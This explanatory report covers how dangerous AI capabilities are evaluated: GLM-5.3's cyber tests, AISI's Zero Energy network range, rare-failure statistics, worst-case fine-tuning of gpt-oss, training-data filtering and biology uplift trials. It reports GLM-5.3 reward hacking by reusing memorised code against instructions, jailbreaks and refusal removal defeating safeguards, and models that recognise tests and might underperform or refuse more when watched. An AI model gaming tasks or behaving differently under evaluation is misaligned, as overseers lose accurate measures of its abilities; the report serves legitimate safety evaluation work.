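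Government testers in two countries supported the company's main claim about its own product, which needed independent checking. CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

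The 29 September report by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic is mainly about safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they say defenders can benefit too.

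Anthropic designed the tests and gains commercially from this contrast, because it sells access to hosted models that compete with Z.AI's. Independent tests also support its finding that the safeguards are weak. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack tasks it was given. When CAISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building an attack. The figures of 64% and 100%, however, come only from Anthropic.

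The percentages matter less for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because people who run the weights themselves can get around the safeguards. Stronger refusals would have slowed casual users of GLM-5.3 more than determined attackers. Anthropic's comparison is therefore partly between open-weight and hosted release.

Irregular's own report, published in October, gives a less favourable assessment of the model's abilities. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several stages that depended on one another. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. But Irregular had seen hosted models begin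 a similar progression with GPT-5.2, about eight months before GLM-5.3. The model therefore looks further behind on long attacks than its CyberGym score suggests.

Irregular made two separate findings related to the "cheating" in Pogorelec's title. In one set of tests, researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they reviewed, the model had used code it memorized in training. This broke no rule, and Irregular has seen hosted models do it too, but it can inflate the score. A model that has memorized the original program can detect what the testers changed, which would not help it find a flaw that had always been there.

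In the other tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model got the expected result by evading a restriction that was the point of the exercise. For companies that want to use the model, this is evidence of a possible malfunction, but it is little help in estimating how much damage a criminal could do with the model.

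Z.AI made its case for release in August, before Anthropic and Irregular published anything. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote. "It must also have an open shield." It offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws. According to Axios, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in was Z.AI's GLM-5.2.

Another argument for tolerating such releases is that nobody can prevent them. A column in Lawfare in July 2026 called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to strengthen their networks instead. In August, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, another of Z.AI's competitors, took the other side and warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the release made both sides more credible. The testers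 broadly agree about what GLM-5.3 can do, but the dispute is over whether defenders will use it to repair flaws faster than attackers use it to exploit them, which CyberGym and ExploitBench don't measure.

### From a high score to a real attack

The *evaluation gap* is the failure of test results to predict real-world usefulness or harm. AISI's hardest test so far is a good example because its conditions are unusually well documented.

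AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every run they completed. AISI had not planted a route for the models to find, and the network's makers, who spent five months building it, expected it to go unsolved for much longer. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, a network with much weaker defences, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

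On the hardest cyber test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes the time in its title from that model's fastest run, which cost about $50. The model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier cyber ranges.

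Zorz (2026) details the test conditions in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Some made the test easier than a real attack, and others made it harder.

| Condition in the Zero Energy test | Difference from a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | Easier than using the public service |
| Automated protection ran, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms | Easier |
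| A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start | Easier |
| One set of Windows protections was off, and the software lacked the latest repairs | Easier than attacking an up-to-date network |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Mixed: less to search, but fewer ways in |
| No human guided the model | Harder than for an attacker working with it |

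Nobody knows how much each condition mattered, so their effects can't be assumed to cancel out. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That is a fair description of their ability in this network, but they could succeed less often against a real company, where somebody might notice the intrusion and shut it down. In the next version of the test, AISI plans to separate some of these effects by starting models either outside the network or with a foothold inside it.

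AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off and warns that the results do not reflect public use, because the public version has OpenAI's safeguards. For an open-weight model, such a test would be close to the conditions that a determined attacker could arrange at home. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open-weight models' lag of 4 to 7 months held, an equally capable one would appear between March and June 2027. This is a simple projection, and the lag has already changed once.

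A test without defenders could greatly overstate how often an attack would succeed. For example, a hypothetical model that always completes a 32-step attack when nobody is watching would score 100% on such a test. If each step had a 3% chance of raising an alarm that made defenders stop the attack, the model would succeed only about 38% of the time (0.97³²). If the chance were 10% per step, it would succeed about 3% of the time. To predict the outcome for a real company, an analyst would need to know how often defenders notice each step, which the Zero Energy test could not measure because it had no defenders.

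Uneven elicitation is another source of error. *Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, for example by improving its instructions, giving it better tools or letting it work longer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores in mathematics were 5 to 10% lower without instructions from Z.AI that only told the model how to lay out its answer. The effect could be larger in hacking, where a model may need tools and days of work. A tester who knows one company's models better than another's may therefore mistake a difference in preparation for a difference in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but AISI says that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped.

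After testers finish, users may spend months improving the tools around a model, and some will find abilities that a two-week evaluation missed. If the model's weights are open, the developer can no longer recall them.

Tests can also mislead when a model has already learned about them in training. For example, Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard tests of ordinary programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that could not have leaked into its training data. Private tests avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check them.

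Some models even recognise that they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common. A model that recognises a test of its safeguards might refuse more often than in ordinary use, which would make it look safer than it is. In a test of dangerous skills, it might deliberately do badly, and the testers would underestimate it. Good safety results and poor capability results therefore deserve the most suspicion. A model can't fake a successful break-in, although, as Irregular found, it may reach a correct answer in a way the testers did not intend.

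Real-world reports have so far matched the test scores only loosely. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was describing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacking largely to ready-made hacking software used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

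The agency's account does not support linking this rise to GLM-5.3 in particular, although that model's weights came out shortly before the rise began. The agency said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would lack. Attackers were doing familiar things faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Tests such as Zero Energy reward original methods of attack, so they do not measure this kind of improvement.

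### Failures too rare for a test to catch

Testers of safeguards often want to show that something almost never happens. They might send a model 10,000 requests and see no harmful answer. This does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails on a share *p* of all requests, the chance that *n* randomly chosen requests produce no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to ask how high *p* could be before this chance drops to 5%:

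(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model doesn't fail in 10,000 test requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A service that handled a billion similar requests could then produce 300,000 failures, though the real number might be far smaller, or even zero. To bring the upper limit down to 300 failures in a billion requests, the testers would need 10 million requests without a failure.

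The same reasoning applies to AISI's network test. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 22%, even on that network. (The shortcut gives 25%, because it is less accurate for small samples.)

The limit of 3 in 10,000 also assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If an automated checker misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. A more serious assumption is that the public's requests resemble those in the test. People who want a harmful answer try variations and share the ones that work, so their requests are not random.

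An average failure rate can hide a request that often produces harmful answers. If one request in 10,000 produces a harmful answer half the time and all the others are safe, the average failure rate is 1 in 20,000. A test of 10,000 random requests would then have about a 61% chance of finding no harmful answers, but anyone who discovered the bad request could get one about half the time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to look for such requests without waiting for a failure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so testers can calculate how likely it is to give a particular harmful answer even if that answer never appears during the test. Jones and colleagues examined how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows, and extrapolated the trend to larger numbers of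 requests. Engineers use similar mathematics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows the idea.

| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (tested) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

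Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the number of zeros in the right-hand column halves, from eight to four to two. If the pattern continues, the next value has one zero. Even if the testers had seen no harmful answers, they would have good reason to expect one soon after release.

Jones and colleagues found that real models followed a regular trend of this kind. They could forecast several undesirable behaviours, including help with making dangerous chemicals, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. This is a large improvement on the rule of three, which only gives an upper limit. But testing 10,000 requests would still only allow forecasts for up to 10 million, and a popular service can receive a hundred times as many. The forecasts also depend on future requests resembling the tested ones, so they are less reliable for a determined attacker than for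 ordinary users. And they apply only to the model as tested, so if somebody downloads the weights and trains them further, nobody has measured the new model's failure rates.

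## Tests of open-weight models after deliberate modification

In *worst-case fine-tuning*, testers train a model further before release, which can partly show how dangerous a hostile user could make it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025 and published the results on the day it released the weights.

### Why tests of the shipped version mislead

One of OpenAI's tests consists of long written questions about creating a biological threat. As released, gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and gave it practice in biology, it scored above 20%, the rough benchmark for human experts. The score of zero reflected only the refusals, which anyone with the weights can remove.

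*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises the developers of other recent open-weight models for estimating possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

Refusals seem to be removable from any current model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including five that researchers had hardened. The testers could remove every model's refusals while lowering its score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Each model's worst result was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. Users can switch off filters outside the model even more easily.

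Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes has this effect, so a clinic that adapts a model to its own records could make it less safe without knowing it.

Removing refusals exposes abilities that the model already has. A more ambitious attacker might try to add new ones, and OpenAI tested for both.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

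Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, a model is rated "High" if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. OpenAI studied whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b up to this level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing the model would noticeably advance what people could already do in biology with open-weight models. The study left out AI self-improvement, a third area in the rules, because the model was not close to High there.

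Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could not build an equivalent model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training. The budget is generous, given that the original training run would cost about $6 million at an assumed $3 per processor-hour, based on the 2.1 million processor-hours reported in OpenAI's model card.

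The extra training was mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an algorithm reinforces the behaviour that scores well. One round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. Wallace and colleagues then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser and another on hacking exercises.

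They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

| Biology test | Expert benchmark | Modified gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 |
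|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on obscure and hands-on expertise | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher benchmark | Below both | Below |
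| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below | Below |

gpt-oss and o3 were about level on this test, and the one-point lead over o3 shouldn't be taken seriously. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, whereas the model card, which covers the released version, puts o3 first on the same questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives the gap as 1.2 points in o3's favour.

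The modified gpt-oss was generally better than the three other open-weight models, but at least one of them came close on most of the tests. The exception was the test with unpublished procedures, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead even before modification.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests, covering dangerous pathogens, laboratory methods, virology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. But the model card's summary of SecureBio's findings places the modified model below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". That judgement also covers longer design tasks and attempts by human testers to get dangerous help, which may explain the difference.

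The extra training did little to improve the model's performance in cybersecurity. The modified model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two fields to the source of the gains. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from better use of the web. But gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging its time or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Repeated attempts would have helped, though slowly. The team estimates that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 tries at each one. Someone searching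 public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder in a live network would risk being noticed.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues found that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available to the public but would not significantly advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

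### The assumptions behind "below o3"

The conclusion depends first on the testers' skill. They had OpenAI's own training system, which few attackers could match. But they say they may have fallen short because their training material was fairly small and left gaps, their tools were simple, and they did not try giving the model the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training.

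The choice of comparison model matters just as much. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold. o3 had already beaten expert scores on three of the four biology tests in use at the time. Scoring below o3 therefore meant scoring below a model that was itself near the threshold, and outsiders cannot tell how near because OpenAI has not published the threshold. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

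For METR's review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR was bound by a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI before publication. It says that OpenAI asked it to remove one passage, about an earlier draft of the study, and that it did so without changing its conclusions.

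Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so their comparison with other open-weight models was uneven. DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 would probably have scored higher with the same training, and releasing gpt-oss would then have appeared to add less risk. This flaw makes the study's estimate of marginal risk more cautious, but it does not show that the existing models were safe.

The baselines were also limited to models available during one summer. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study, too late for SecureBio's tests, but OpenAI's own comparisons found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Because marginal risk is measured against other available models, the risk added by gpt-oss shrank within weeks even though gpt-oss had not changed.

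Models released since then have raised the baseline much further, most clearly in hacking. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could finish any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided, whereas GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's in 2026. The two sets of attacks differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but o3 is no longer a reasonable choice to represent the frontier of hacking ability. If OpenAI released gpt-oss for the first time today, it would add even less to what attackers can already download. A new model at the level of GLM-5.3 would need its own worst-case test, because the reassuring result from 2025 would not apply to it.

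Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at GLM-5.3's developer, say that testing a model under hostile fine-tuning is necessary before an open release. They add that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This limits both who can attack such a model and who can check a developer's claims about it.

### Attempts to make retraining harder

Safeguards that survived retraining would make the worst case less severe. Most attempts to build them start with a finished model. Some train it to refuse even under simulated attack, while others, known as unlearning, try to remove particular knowledge. Neither approach has worked well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Hossain and colleagues also defeated the safeguards in all five hardened models they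 attacked.

Researchers who invent defences against hostile training tend to test them too gently. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best resisted only several hundred steps.

Another approach is to filter the training data to keep the knowledge out from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. A keyword search first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In one version of the filter, a small AI model then classified the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing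 power needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The test questions covered harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models could not compare a list of possible answers, they did no better than chance. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand.

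This is still a modest obstacle in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 at the same assumed price of $3 an hour per processor. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a short attack could easily run a longer one. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, and note that the harmless research collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. It is unknown how much material an attacker would need to teach a model truly dangerous knowledge.

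Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the missing information, which the models could use to answer correctly. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of such topics helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. This weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, because a person could read it without a model's help, but it matters more if the model can interpret or apply information that the person would not understand.

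### A case where filtering did little

OpenAI had filtered the data for gpt-oss as well, with much less effect. It reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous knowledge and cut several biology-related collections by about half. To see whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability without the same cut to its biology data. They expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology once refusals were removed from both models, but it did not do worse.

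One plausible reason is that a model can learn most of what a large collection contains from half of it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every relevant document, and accepted that they would lose many harmless ones too. The comparison with o4-mini is also rough, since the two models may differ in other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering may depend on how developers do it, and complain that model cards often omit how much data a developer removed. Without that figure, outsiders have little idea how much protection to expect when a company says it "filtered" its data.

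More precise filtering of training data may help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the related subject of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. Undoing the word-level filter took 13 times as much further training as undoing a leading unlearning method.

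In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training text and also regularly interrupted training to push the model away from predicting some of them. For a model with about a billion weights, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make it predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, and general performance suffered little.

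Even so, an attacker could undo the defence by this measure with 2.09 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the text used to train the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, or some 20 billion for the largest. However, the suppressed model still answered medical questions worse than the filtered one, even after a longer attack.

Filtering alone gave way after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment but resisted 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment because the two used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which probably improves quickly as the model picks up the vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. A count of tokens or steps therefore means little unless we know which test defined success.

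All these experiments used small language models and harmless substitutes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the results hold for models trained on biological sequences, and sets out to measure how hard it is to restore abilities that filtering has removed. It also describes an alternative in which developers confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training and remove that part before release. They could keep the complete version for trusted users.

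### Why knowledge is easier to keep out than behaviour

Filtering training data has worked better against specialist knowledge than against general behaviour such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests. In some earlier experiments, models trained on less toxic text became easier to trick after safety training. The researchers suggested that a model has to learn about bad behaviour to avoid it.

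O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of behaviour but not of knowledge. The details of a laboratory technique are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents has little from which to reconstruct them. Rudeness requires no special facts, and a model can learn it from countless ordinary conversations, which no filter could remove entirely without ruining the model. Learning to agree to a request requires even less, because developers already train useful assistants to do so.

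Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with medical words filtered out of its training data refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. An insult can consist entirely of familiar words, so it gives no such clue. The precision of the filter mattered here too, because a model trained with whole documents removed was poor at telling medical questions from others.

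Hacking falls between the two. It takes specialist knowledge, but programmers need much of the same knowledge to write and repair software. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. Developers also have a commercial reason not to try, since they market their models largely on programming ability. Filtering, the best-supported defence against retraining, may therefore be least effective for hacking, the field where open-weight models have recently advanced most.

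### What a failed attack can establish

Testers who make a model dangerous prove that it can be done with their budget, but a failed attempt proves much less, because another team might succeed with better material or more time. The best score testers reach is a *lower bound* on the worst case, meaning that an attacker could do at least this well. O'Brien and colleagues say the same of their own attacks on filtered models.

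The bound set by a worst-case test also becomes outdated. The weights of gpt-oss have not changed since August 2025, but people who want to modify them now have better AI models to help write the software and prepare training material. They could probably do more with the same budget today, so a developer that relies on such a test would have to repeat it.

The attacker's budget also does not limit how many people could benefit, because only one group would need the money and expertise, and everybody else could download the result. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's study did not cover such a case.

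Testing a model cannot show whether any group will modify a model in this way, because that depends on motives and opportunities. People already share open-weight models with the refusals removed, but removing refusals takes far fewer resources than teaching a model new skills in biology. Expected harm depends on both the number of attempts and their chance of success, and a worst-case test helps estimate the chance of success but not the number of attempts. Even the chance of success remains uncertain, because a model that can find the error in a written laboratory procedure may not be able to guide a novice through carrying it out.

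## Randomised trials of what people achieve with a model

A model's *uplift* is how much better a person does with it than the same person would do without it. Researchers can measure this by giving the model to some people, withholding it from others and comparing what the two groups achieve. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the largest ones on dangerous skills have mostly dealt with biology.

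### Why uplift needs a control group

To measure how much a chatbot helps people, researchers need a control group that works without it. Suppose 30 out of 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory task with a chatbot. If 28 out of 100 similar people could have done it with a search engine, the chatbot added only two percentage points. The researchers can't get this comparison by retesting the same novices without the chatbot, because they would remember what they learned the first time.

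Researchers should assign participants to groups at random. If people chose for themselves, the most motivated might pick the chatbot, and the researchers would mistake the effect of their motivation for an effect of the model. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured.

What a trial measures also depends on the tools its control group uses. If the control group uses a search engine, the trial shows how much AI helps beyond internet search. If it uses an older open-weight model, the trial shows the marginal risk of a new release, which can be close to zero even if both models help a great deal.

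The early studies were small, and some had no control group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists biological information with both peaceful and harmful uses. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The exercise had no control group, so nobody could tell what the participants would have found online without the chatbots. The research organisation RAND then randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, either with the internet alone or with a language model as well. It found no statistically significant difference in the viability of their plans, but with so few teams it could have detected only a very large difference.

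AI companies have run trials too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The paper adds that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants.

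### Two studies from February 2026

Two more ambitious studies came out in February 2026, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

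Hong and colleagues set participants five tasks that used harmless materials and together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI |
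|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as the main measure. Five people completed all three without AI, and four did so with it. A difference of one person doesn't suggest that AI did harm. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

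None of the differences in the table is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference on the cell-growing task came closest, and the AI group finished that task about six days sooner on average.

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result, although several alternative models gave similar estimates.

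AI users also got further through the tasks. Their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In an analysis that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio, studied computer-based biology tasks. Their 57 novices answered hard questions and solved design problems, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

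That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, not the share of right answers. The share rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts with only the internet scored 31%. On a test of molecular biology, the experts outscored the novices with AI, 33% to 25%.

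The novices often did worse than the AI models did alone. On the molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult several models. Many people evidently failed to get the best answer from the AI, or got it but didn't trust it.

### Why the results differ

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
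| Work | Physical tasks in a laboratory | Questions and design problems on a computer |
| Time | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for a task |
| Measure | Completing all three core tasks | Share of correct answers |
| Without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Just over 17% |

Much of the conflict comes from the work itself. Someone who copies a correct answer from a chatbot gets full marks on a test, but in a laboratory the person still has to carry out the advice. One of Zhang and colleagues' own tasks hints at the importance of finding information. When they gave everybody the key scientific paper for a virology problem, novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. (Some refusals by the models and a missing part of the instructions make this result hard to interpret.)

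Laboratory work also needs *tacit knowledge*, such as how to keep cells free of contamination, which people usually acquire by practice or by watching somebody else. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

But lack of hands-on skill cannot explain the whole result. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it requires such skill, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where participants had to choose the right materials from a long list. AI users submitted their first requests sooner, but were no quicker to request the correct materials. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. A novice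 may follow bad advice that an expert would reject.

A much larger study by Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, shows that a model's effect isn't always large when the task involves no laboratory work. They asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with either a search engine or an unreleased AI model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. In biology, the model made no material difference, even though experts rated its instruction as good as an expert teacher's in 19% of the plans they assessed. The model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards and reported that the model no longer crossed the threshold.

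Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. A smaller benefit could therefore exist in biology. The model they tested may also have been weaker than those in the other two studies. Still, writing a complete plan is closer to a real attack than answering a question, and the benefit of AI was again harder to find.

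The choice of measure widened the gap between the two February studies. The Active Site trial's main measure counted participants as failures if they grew cells and produced the virus but did not assemble the DNA, so help with two core tasks could not make up for bad advice on the third. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, so AI could raise the score on any question where it helped.

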